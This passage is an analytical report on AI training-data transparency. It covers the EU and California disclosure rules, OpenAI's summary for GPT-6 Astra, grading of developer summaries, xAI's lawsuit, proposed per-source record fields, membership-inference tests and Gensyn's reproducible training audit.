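The domain list is the most useful part of the form for website owners. A developer ranks the domains it crawled by how much content came from each and lists the top 10%, so a large company that collected text from five million domains would have to list 500,000. A small company lists the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so it would list 1,000 for the same crawl. The Commission recommends but does not require that developers answer questions from owners of unlisted domains.

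Pages that a developer got from Common Crawl don't count towards the domain list, because somebody else collected them. A reader who knew which monthly crawls a developer had used could look up most sites in Common Crawl's public index, although the index doesn't show some publishers' pages that are still in the files.

The last part of the form covers how the developer respected opt-outs from text and data mining and how it kept out illegal content. The Commission excludes "data selection practices" meant to make the model more capable, so developers can keep their quality filters secret. They also don't have to report using a model to clean or enrich data. Microsoft AI, for example, used Alibaba's Qwen3 to help choose web pages about code, and the form has no mandatory field for that. It also has no field for why a developer chose or rejected a source.

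### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. The summary follows the Commission's form closely, and OpenAI ticked the top size box for every medium: over 10 trillion tokens of text, over a billion images, and over a million hours each of audio and video.

OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, without a link or crawl dates. If it applied the 3% rule to text correctly, no other public text dataset exceeded that threshold. It also ticked the boxes for public image, video and audio datasets but names none. For all of those to stay at or below 3%, each medium would need at least 34 datasets of similar size. That is unlikely, so the list is probably incomplete.

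The Commission asks developers whether they have commercial licences from rights holders and offers two answers, yes and no. OpenAI added a third, "Other", and ticked it. It says it enters "broad partnerships" that may include access to non-public archives and metadata. It names no partners, and the Commission doesn't require it to.

OpenAI names its crawler, GPTBot, and states that it respects robots.txt and is not designed to get around paywalls. Where the form calls for domain names, OpenAI instead gives kinds of site, such as technical repositories, legal and government resources, document-sharing services, community sites and "region-specific portals". The form, the European Commission's *General FAQ* and a footnote in the Commission's notice all call for a list of the domains. The passage with the footnote gives slight support to OpenAI's approach, because it refers to a list in "summarised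 narrative form".

OpenAI doesn't mention news in its description of crawled content, although news is the first kind of website in the Commission's list of examples and news publishers are suing the company. OpenAI's phrase "general-interest content" could include news, so the omission doesn't show that the model wasn't trained on it.

OpenAI gives the crawl period as "approximately March 2013" to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015, so it can't have crawled pages in 2013. Either it got older pages from someone else's archive or the date refers to something other than crawling, and OpenAI doesn't explain which. It also writes that "some data" dates from no later than 6 August 2026, which doesn't show how recent the rest is.

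**User data.** OpenAI answers no when asked whether it trained on interactions with the model, but yes when asked about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" presumably refers to conversations with GPT-6 Astra itself, which OpenAI had not yet released, so that answer alone would give the wrong impression.

In the most informative answer, on synthetic data, OpenAI names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as models whose output it used, along with unnamed specialised models of its own and from other companies. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4 in the same field. A reader can therefore trace part of GPT-6 Astra's training text through two generations of models. How much of the text came from these models remains unknown, as do all the other proportions.

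The two summaries are almost word for word the same, apart from the model's name, the dates and the list of models that wrote synthetic data. Both use the same sentence about the most relevant domains. The crawl period for GPT-5.5 starts in "approximately 2018", five years later than for GPT-6 Astra, with no reason given. The GPT-5.5 summary is labelled "v1" and dated 29 July 2026, more than three months after the model went on the EU market and four days before the AI Office could impose fines.

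### How the Dublin researchers grade summaries

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab of Trinity College Dublin have been collecting and grading the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divided the form into 242 checks, such as one for the developer's name and another for its contact details. An evaluator scores each check 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partly sufficient) or 0 (insufficient), multiplies the score by a weight for importance, and averages the results.

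The evaluators give each summary two grades, one for transparency and one for usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines how easily people can find and use the document with how well they can understand it. The evaluators treat optional fields as required, so a developer who only meets the legal minimum loses points. They skip fields that don't apply, so a developer who never ran a crawler isn't penalized for listing no domains.

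That last rule favours certain developers. Bria AI, an image company, earned high grades for a model trained only on licensed data, and the Commission requires very little information about such data. A high grade means that the developer filled in the applicable fields clearly and fully. Readers may still learn little, and outsiders can't check the answers against the corpus.

The published totals also don't match the described method. Blankvoort and colleagues write that the overall score is the average of the section scores. The six usefulness scores for Bielik, a Polish model, average 83.5%, but the published figure is 71.1%, which earned a C+. Another summary got a B+ with 82.5%. One evaluator scored each summary and a second checked the work with the first, so the second check was not independent. Small differences between grades therefore mean little, though the gap between the top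 and bottom grades is too wide for these discrepancies in the arithmetic to explain.

The number of summaries has grown quickly:

| Date (2026) | Summaries found | Models with none found |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 | Not counted, but none from the leading developers |
| 7 August | 39 | 20 |
| Early December | 80 | 46 |

In December 2025, four months after the AI Act's duty to publish training-data summaries began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) needed only three short paragraphs to quote everything that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published about the training data for their newest models. All three companies had signed a code of practice under the Act. The developers of SmolLM3, Apertus and Bielik had published full summaries by January 2026, and Blankvoort and colleagues concluded in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting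 a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that large companies could clearly do so too. Most of the leading developers published theirs only as enforcement approached.

The December figures come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a web page with grades for 64 of the 80 summaries. These are some of them:

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
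| Baguettotron and Monad | PleIAs | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Of the 64 summaries, 27 got D+ or lower for usefulness, including all six from OpenAI and all eight from Anthropic. Only the Phi-4 summary got an F. Microsoft never labelled that document as the summary required by law, and because it released Phi-4 in 2024, it has until August 2027 to publish one.

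The Swiss developers of Apertus filled in every field, marking those that didn't apply, and earned full marks for their list of public datasets. Apertus is easier to document than GPT-6 Astra because its web text came from public datasets and its developers had no crawler of their own to report. But the same rules apply to the public part of OpenAI's data, for which OpenAI names a single dataset without giving its dates.

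In its August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Lab criticised Google for covering broad families such as "Gemini Pro" with one document, even when it had trained the models quite differently. Anthropic publishes a summary for each model, so readers can see how they differ. But like OpenAI, it is vague about dates, saying that "some data" was collected up to a certain point.

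The same review found that no developer had listed the domains it crawled. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version. Mistral left out the name of its crawler, which a site owner needs in order to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain filters for illegal content, without saying whether it used them on the model in question. No developer mentioned the sources at issue in copyright suits.

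The Lab's list of 46 models without a summary is preliminary, and some of those models may not need one. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab acknowledges that one document might cover both if Luna is the base model for Sol. Fourteen of the 46 models are Google's, which may partly reflect the practice of using one summary for a whole model family. The AI Office is investigating compliance, and its decisions should show whether a description such as "region-specific portals" is acceptable in place of a list of names.

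### xAI's lawsuit and the case for secrecy

Developers argue that training data is one of the few things that sets their models apart. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, writes that developers spend heavily on finding good data, particularly from sources their competitors don't use, and that a model trained on such data can answer in ways rival models can't. If developers had to describe their datasets publicly, xAI argues, competitors could use the same sources without paying to find them. xAI also argues that consumers would gain little, because they care about how well a model works and not about technical details of its data.

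Experiments support part of this argument, because models trained on differently filtered versions of the same crawl can score very differently. But neither law requires a developer to publish its filter or its mixture weights. On filtering, California requires developers to disclose only whether they cleaned the data and why.

Open Future, by contrast, argues that all the large developers pretrain on essentially the same public text, so complete summaries would reveal no trade secrets and the lists of top domains would look nearly identical. This is plausible for web crawl, but nobody can test it until at least two developers publish their lists. It is less convincing for private collections, such as a newspaper archive that one company has licensed or books it has scanned. The Commission lets developers leave such collections unnamed, but AB 2013 has no similar exception for the sources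 or owners of datasets, so on this point xAI's objection is stronger against California's law than it would be against the European one.

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 and published a short disclosure the next day that it said revealed no trade secrets. It asked the federal court to block the law while the case went on, on three grounds:

- **Taking property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and xAI argues that forcing it to publish a trade secret destroys the secret's value.
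- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak.
- **Vagueness.** The law doesn't make clear which datasets it covers or how much detail is enough.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had not identified any of its own or claimed that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". It was hard for xAI to be more specific, because describing a secret precisely in a public filing makes it less secret. Sokhansanj notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published disclosures without apparent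 difficulty, which also weakens xAI's claim.

Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products. He therefore applied an intermediate test instead of strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is tightly fitted to it. He found xAI's claim that no consumer could use the information hard to believe. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its free-speech claim, since the evidence was too limited to show whether California had demanded more than it needed. He also rejected the vagueness claim for the time being, noting that xAI used the word "dataset" without difficulty in its own complaint.

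xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It repeated its three arguments, and added in its reply that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California answered that the summaries are factual product information, that high-level descriptions are enough, and that xAI still hadn't identified a secret it would have to publish. The state also argued that the summaries help people judge where a model's biases might come from. This may be a risky argument. xAI had told the lower court that the law was aimed at biased datasets, which would make the disclosures more controversial and harder to defend, and Bernal rejected that partly because the language about bias came from a labour group and not from legislators.

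Outside groups got involved because the ruling could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad decision for the company, now called SpaceXAI, could threaten the disclosure rules in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten them less. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California and argues for a relaxed test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product.

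The appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. It is deciding only whether to block the law temporarily, and developers still have to publish their summaries until it rules.

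## What a record should state about each source

A developer can complete California's summary or the European Union's form without giving enough detail for anyone to find a source again or work out how often the model was trained on it. To provide that detail, a developer would have to record eleven things about each source. The last column gives a problem caused by a missing or wrong entry.

| Field | What the builder writes down | What goes wrong otherwise |
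|---|---|---|
| Original publisher | Who first published the text, as well as where the builder downloaded it | Nobody outside OpenAI knows whose books were in Books1 and Books2 |
| Collection method and dates | The crawl, dump or scan, with its first and last dates | RedPajama's builders had to guess which Common Crawl snapshots Meta had used |
| Upstream datasets | Every earlier dataset the text passed through, with versions | The same web page enters a mixture under two names, as in OPEN-1B |
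| Selection rule and reason | The filter, its threshold, and why the builder chose them | Readers may take a website's search option for a quality standard, as with BookCorpus's 20,000-word minimum |
| Share removed at each step | Documents and tokens left after each filter, in order | Readers can't tell how many good papers AI2 lost to failed PDF conversions |
| Reformatting | The conversion tool, and what it deleted or reordered | Long documents stop partway through for no visible reason |
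| Licence evidence | The terms, where they appear, and who checked them | An uploader who never owned a work marks it CC BY, and builders believe the label |
| Size in the pool | Bytes, documents and tokens after cleaning | A count that includes deliberate repeats overstates the Pile's documents by 44% |
| Weight in the mixture | The source's share of training tokens | People mistake the crawl's 82% of GPT-3's pool for its 60% of the mixture |
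| Passes | How many times training read the source | The EU's 3% rule lets a developer leave a small, repeated source unnamed |
| File hashes | A fingerprint of each file | Two developers both write "RedPajama", but only one has the copy with Books3 |

Builders easily neglect the upstream entry because it concerns work that others did. MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* (2024) reports that information about origins and restrictions often gets lost as developers combine and recombine datasets.

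The selection entry should state more than the filter's threshold. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that developers' values can enter a model through how they define a quality filter. If the filter is a classifier, the record should therefore name the examples it was trained on.

A record should also give more evidence of a source's licence than the licence's name. Donaghy and colleagues describe all four of OPEN-1B's sources as permissively licensed, including Proof-Pile-2. Over half of Proof-Pile-2 is arXiv papers, and arXiv lets authors choose terms that don't permit reuse, so the description may be wrong for many of the papers even if it is right for the collection.

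A record should state each source's pool size, weight and number of passes so that readers can check for errors. A reader who knows the total number of training tokens can calculate any one of these figures from the other two. OpenAI published all three for GPT-3, and the figures for WebText2 don't agree, so at least one of them must be wrong.

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file changes the hash, so two people can check that they have the same corpus by comparing hashes instead of exchanging terabytes of data.

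### The existing schemes

Datasheets consist of open questions with answers in prose. Several newer schemes use fixed fields that people can compare and software can read.

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers from MIT and elsewhere, traces datasets from their origin to their use. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, its tool generates a summary of a dataset's creators, sources, licences and allowable uses. This is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a dataset is safe to use. Because the summaries describe other people's datasets, the researchers have to rely on whatever information the creators provided.

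The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large companies, published its Data Provenance Standards in 2024 for data that passes between organisations. The fields fall into three groups: source, provenance and use. They cover who issued the dataset, when and how the data was generated, where to find the records of upstream datasets, and which licence applies. This scheme has the clearest place for recording upstream datasets.

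Croissant, a file format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, documents files best. It lists each file with its hash and describes how the files fit together, so a program can load the data and confirm that it has the right copy. An optional extension has fields for recording how the data was collected and preprocessed. The Open Data Institute (ODI) names Croissant and Hugging Face's dataset cards as examples of standardised transparency guidelines that developers are adopting.

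None of the three schemes has a field for weight or passes, because the schemes describe datasets, and weight and passes belong to a training run. Proof-Pile-2, for example, made up 8% of OPEN-1B's mixture, while AI2 used only the dataset's arXiv papers for Olmo 3, at less than 1% of the mixture. A developer therefore needs one record that stays with the dataset and another for each training run that lists the datasets by hash, with their weights and passes.

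The three schemes also lack a dedicated field for the builder's reasons. Data statements, a form of documentation for language datasets, offer a precedent. A Virginia General Assembly brief on AI training data lists "curation rationale" among their categories. Many documentation tools have been proposed, and *From Reflection to Repair* (2026) reviews 59 academic works on them and examines why such tools have struggled to become standard.

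### Olmo 3's arXiv papers, field by field

AI2 publishes more about its data than almost any other developer, so one of its sources is a fair test of how complete a record can be today. For Olmo 3, AI2 took arXiv papers from Proof-Pile-2, whose builders had taken them from RedPajama. Each entry in the table comes from the account by Ettinger and colleagues.

| Field | Entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original publisher | arXiv, where researchers post their own papers | The authors of each paper |
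| Collection method and dates | Cutoff of April 2023 | How RedPajama's builders got the files, and the earliest date |
| Upstream datasets | Proof-Pile-2, from RedPajama | The version of each |
| Selection rule and reason | Chosen mainly because it keeps the original LaTeX, which teaches mathematics and its formatting | Which papers the earlier builders left out |
| Share removed at each step | None | All steps |
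| Reformatting | LaTeX notation kept | What the earlier builders cut |
| Licence evidence | None | The terms of each paper |
| Size in the pool | 21.4 billion tokens, 3.95 million documents | Bytes, and what counts as a document |
| Weight in the mixture | 0.86% (50.8 billion tokens) | None |
| Passes | About 2.4, calculated from the token counts | Whether every paper got the same number |
| File hashes | None, but AI2 has released the files, so anyone can compute them | A hash of the text in the order the model read it |

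AI2 counted the documents left after every filtering step for its web pages and PDFs but gives no such counts for this source, because other people did the filtering. Tracing the data back through earlier datasets can partly fill some gaps. RedPajama's builders copied Meta's recipe for LLaMA, so the papers have probably lost their titles, authors' names and bibliographies. Finding out whether Proof-Pile-2's builders cut anything else would require checking their documentation.

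arXiv passed two million papers only in January 2022, so the pool's 3.95 million documents can't all be different arXiv papers from before April 2023. Either some papers appear more than once or the builders split them into pieces. Ettinger and colleagues describe the mixture's 9.10 million documents as "unique", but that is 2.3 times the number in the pool. The number of tokens grew by a similar factor, 2.4, so the 9.10 million almost certainly counts repeats.

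The token counts are no easier to compare. RedPajama's arXiv text came to 28 billion tokens and AI2's to 21.4 billion. OPEN-1B's copy was about 19 billion, if the 29:15:11 ratio that Donaghy and colleagues give for the three parts of Proof-Pile-2 refers to tokens. The three projects used different tokenizers, which might explain the whole difference, or a filter might have removed a quarter of the text. Recording the size in bytes would help determine which explanation is right.

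The number of passes depends on the model. AI2's mixture has 5.93 trillion tokens, but its 32-billion-parameter model trained on about 5.5 trillion. If the papers were spread evenly through the mixture, that model trained on them about 2.2 times.

The training data may also include some arXiv papers in PDF form, because AI2's PDF crawler could have collected papers that were already in the arXiv text. Ettinger and colleagues describe removing near-copies among the PDFs, but not comparing the PDFs with the LaTeX text from arXiv.

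According to Ettinger and colleagues, the released mixtures are reconstructions of the data sampled during training, so hashes of those files would identify the reconstruction, not the sequence of text the model was trained on.

### Why the builder chose it

In October 2026, Orr argued that the laws in California and Europe focus on the wrong thing because they require developers to disclose what their data contains but not why they chose it. A longer list of contents would not reveal those reasons, which Orr says determine whose data goes in, whose interests the developer protects and who bears the harm.

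Orr's best example is the web crawlers that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run for themselves. Outsiders don't know how these crawlers discover new pages or which ones they fetch first. A regional newspaper that finds its site missing from a developer's list of domains can't tell whether the crawler never found the site, ranked it too low or obeyed a block, and it would have to respond differently in each case.

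The reason for choosing a source is the easiest entry to make up. An outsider with the files can check a filter's threshold and the share of pages it removed, but usually can't check a motive. "We chose this source for its quality" fits almost any source. A reason is worth more if the builder writes it down when choosing the source, names the alternatives and gives the results of any trials. The Soofi S developers partly did this by listing the sources they had considered and rejected.

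AI2 gives a good, specific reason for using arXiv papers in Olmo 3, and a reader can confirm it by looking for LaTeX in the files. But Ettinger and colleagues don't explain why they kept a copy from April 2023 for a model released in late 2025, when arXiv had more than two years of newer papers. The papers' weight in the training mix needs a different kind of explanation, because AI2 calculated it. Training made 2.4 passes over the papers, well below AI2's cap on repetition, so the cap on arXiv itself didn't set their weight.

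### Cost, trade secrets and lawsuits

Most of such a record takes little work to produce. Hugging Face's *AI Data Transparency Remarks for NAIAC Panel* argues that, with proper governance, documenting and measuring datasets comes at "marginal cost". That is plausible for counts, weights and hashes, which the pipeline already produces or can compute as it processes the data. Licence evidence takes more work. The Common Pile's builders had to check a thousand web domains by hand, and a builder with billions of pages couldn't check each one that way.

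Trade secrecy is a stronger objection, but only for some fields. In AI2's experiments, quite different mixtures scored almost equally well, so a rival would gain little from copying the exact mixture weights. Filters and privately licensed sources are worth more, so developers could reasonably keep those confidential while publishing where the public text came from and how often the model was trained on it.

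Lawsuits probably explain more of the silence than either. In *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, Matulionyte (2026) counts more than forty legal actions against AI producers in the United States alone. Blankvoort and colleagues write that developers became more secretive to gain a competitive advantage and to avoid liability.

A developer with something to hide may sensibly prefer to break California's disclosure law, AB 2013, because the penalties are small compared with the possible copyright liability. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that AB 2013 would probably be enforced through another California law, which carries civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

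Legal risk explains why developers say little about their sources, but it is a poor reason to let them, because a record creates the most risk for developers whose sources are most doubtful. The objection is fairer from a developer that believes its training was lawful but would still have to pay to defend it in court.

Developers can also protect themselves by disclosing too broadly and vaguely. Shen and colleagues compare this with food labels: after US rules required companies to declare sesame, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for leaving something out. OpenAI's statement that its data "may be protected by copyright" gives the company similar protection, but authors can't use it to find out whether their work was included.

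### Private audit

A private audit would address much of the objection about secrecy. The developer would give an independent auditor the full record and access to the corpus, and publish a shorter version. If the developer also published a hash of the full record when training ended, the auditor could detect any later changes to it. Courts already do something similar during lawsuits. Shen and colleagues describe a US ruling that allowed data owners to inspect developers' training data.

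Such a system needs auditors. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Shen and colleagues report that the agency and the Department of Agriculture nonetheless stopped using random sampling to verify labels. Both agencies employ many scientists, but few if any AI experts work in government agencies. An inspector without that expertise might search a corpus only for exact strings and so miss paraphrases and translations.

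An audit also doesn't help a novelist who wants to know whether a particular book was used for training. Shen and colleagues discuss a more direct remedy, membership access, which lets anyone submit a document and learn whether it is in the training data. No current policy requires this. It would reveal much less about a developer's methods than a full record, and an auditor could check the answers against the corpus. Developers would still resist it, because every "yes" could lead to a legal claim. Private audits therefore address concerns about trade secrets well but only partly address concerns about lawsuits.

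### Testing a model for a given text

Without access, outsiders have to work from substitutes. Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* gives the example of the Washington Post, which analysed C4 because it couldn't see the corpus behind ChatGPT. The alternative is to question the model itself. Membership inference is a test of whether a model trained on a given text, and it relies on models usually being better at predicting text they have read. The tester computes a score s for the text x and the model M, and concludes that x was in the training data if

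s(x; M) ≥ λ,

where λ is a threshold the tester chooses.

Some texts are easy to predict even if the model was never trained on them. One method, Zlib, accounts for this by comparing the model's prediction error with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. If the model predicts a text well but the program can't shrink it much, the model was probably trained on it.

Shi and colleagues built OLMo-Detect, released in October 2026, to find out how well such tests work. They used AI2's OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. For unseen texts, they took documents from AI2's sources that AI2 hadn't used, and discarded any in which 20% or more of the 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive words or word pieces) also occurred in the training data. They picked training texts that matched the unseen ones in length and vocabulary and, where possible, in quality and date. As a check,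 they trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart from the words alone, without the model, and it did no better than guessing.

Eighteen methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data were compared by AUC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The best methods, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, reached 0.68.

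If the scores for seen and unseen texts formed two bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUC of 0.68 that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen texts would catch only about 16% of the texts the model was trained on. That is far too weak to prove whether a single article was in the training data.

The results also vary by type of text. These are average AUCs for the methods that worked best overall:

| Text | AUC |
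|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 0.88 |
| Web pages from DCLM-Baseline | 0.62 |
| Python code | 0.59 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.57 |
| Academic papers | 0.50 |

The method performs best on purpose-built mathematics problems, a tiny part of a corpus, and at or near chance on the kinds of text that make up most of it. OLMo-Detect has no separate category for books or news, the subjects of most of the lawsuits described above.

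Combining weak signals from thousands of articles works only if the publisher also has articles the model has not seen that resemble the seen ones in every other way. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups, the AUC of individual methods changed by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down. On the mathematical web pages, the AUC of a test based on plain prediction error rose by 0.29, and that of Zlib fell by 0.31. A newspaper that compared its old articles with those it published after the model's cutoff would have the same problem, because the subjects and names in the news would have changed.

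Three other limits apply even with good controls:

- The tester needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token, which companies with closed models often don't provide.
- The test works only on texts the tester already has, so it can't reveal a source that nobody suspects.
- A model can sometimes complete a passage word for word without having trained on it, as Shen and colleagues note, so even an exact quotation isn't proof.

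This method can't cover Olmo 3's arXiv papers either. AI2 used the same source for OLMo 2, and Shi and colleagues had to leave it out of the benchmark because no unseen arXiv text passed the 13-gram check. That may be because OLMo 2's training data includes a second collection of academic papers.

### Replaying the training run

Gensyn's OPEN-1B offers much stronger evidence, but only because its developer designed the whole run for inspection. Publishing the data and code isn't enough to prove that a model came from them. Computers round numbers as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips add in different orders. Two people who train on different chips with the same data and code will therefore get slightly different models, and neither can tell whether rounding or undisclosed data caused the difference.

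Donaghy and colleagues removed that ambiguity. They fixed the order of every addition, so that an Nvidia GPU, an ordinary processor and an Apple chip produce identical results down to the last bit. They also generated the order of the training documents from a single published seed, independently of the number of machines. An audit then has four steps:

1. The auditor loads one of the saved copies of the model, which Gensyn published for every 100 training steps.
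2. The audit program reconstructs the exact documents that the cluster read in the next step.
3. It repeats the work of each of the 48 GPUs, one after another, on a single machine.
4. The auditor compares the hash of the result with the one Gensyn published for that step.

A match shows that the model read those documents at that point in training and nothing else. Membership inference can't show this for any text.

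Checking the whole run this way would take one of the original GPUs more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Coverage matters because Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few documents are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If volunteers checked a random tenth of the steps, a single altered step would have a nine in ten chance of going unchecked. They would also rely on Gensyn's own software for the exact arithmetic, which the company describes as proprietary.

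The method is demanding for the developer as well. Training ran about five times slower than with standard software, not counting the hashing, which added about six seconds to each step. Gensyn could train on only 400 billion tokens, a tenth of what AI2 used for its OLMo 2 model of similar size, and OPEN-1B scores lower than that model on average. No developer has yet trained a large model this way.

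The audit covers what happened after Gensyn assembled its files. Donaghy and colleagues relied on the earlier builders' quality filters and added only a few of their own, so any error about a document's origin or licence carried over into the training run. OPEN-1B's data includes the arXiv papers from Proof-Pile-2. An auditor can confirm which of these papers were used in training and at which step, but not which licence terms their authors chose.
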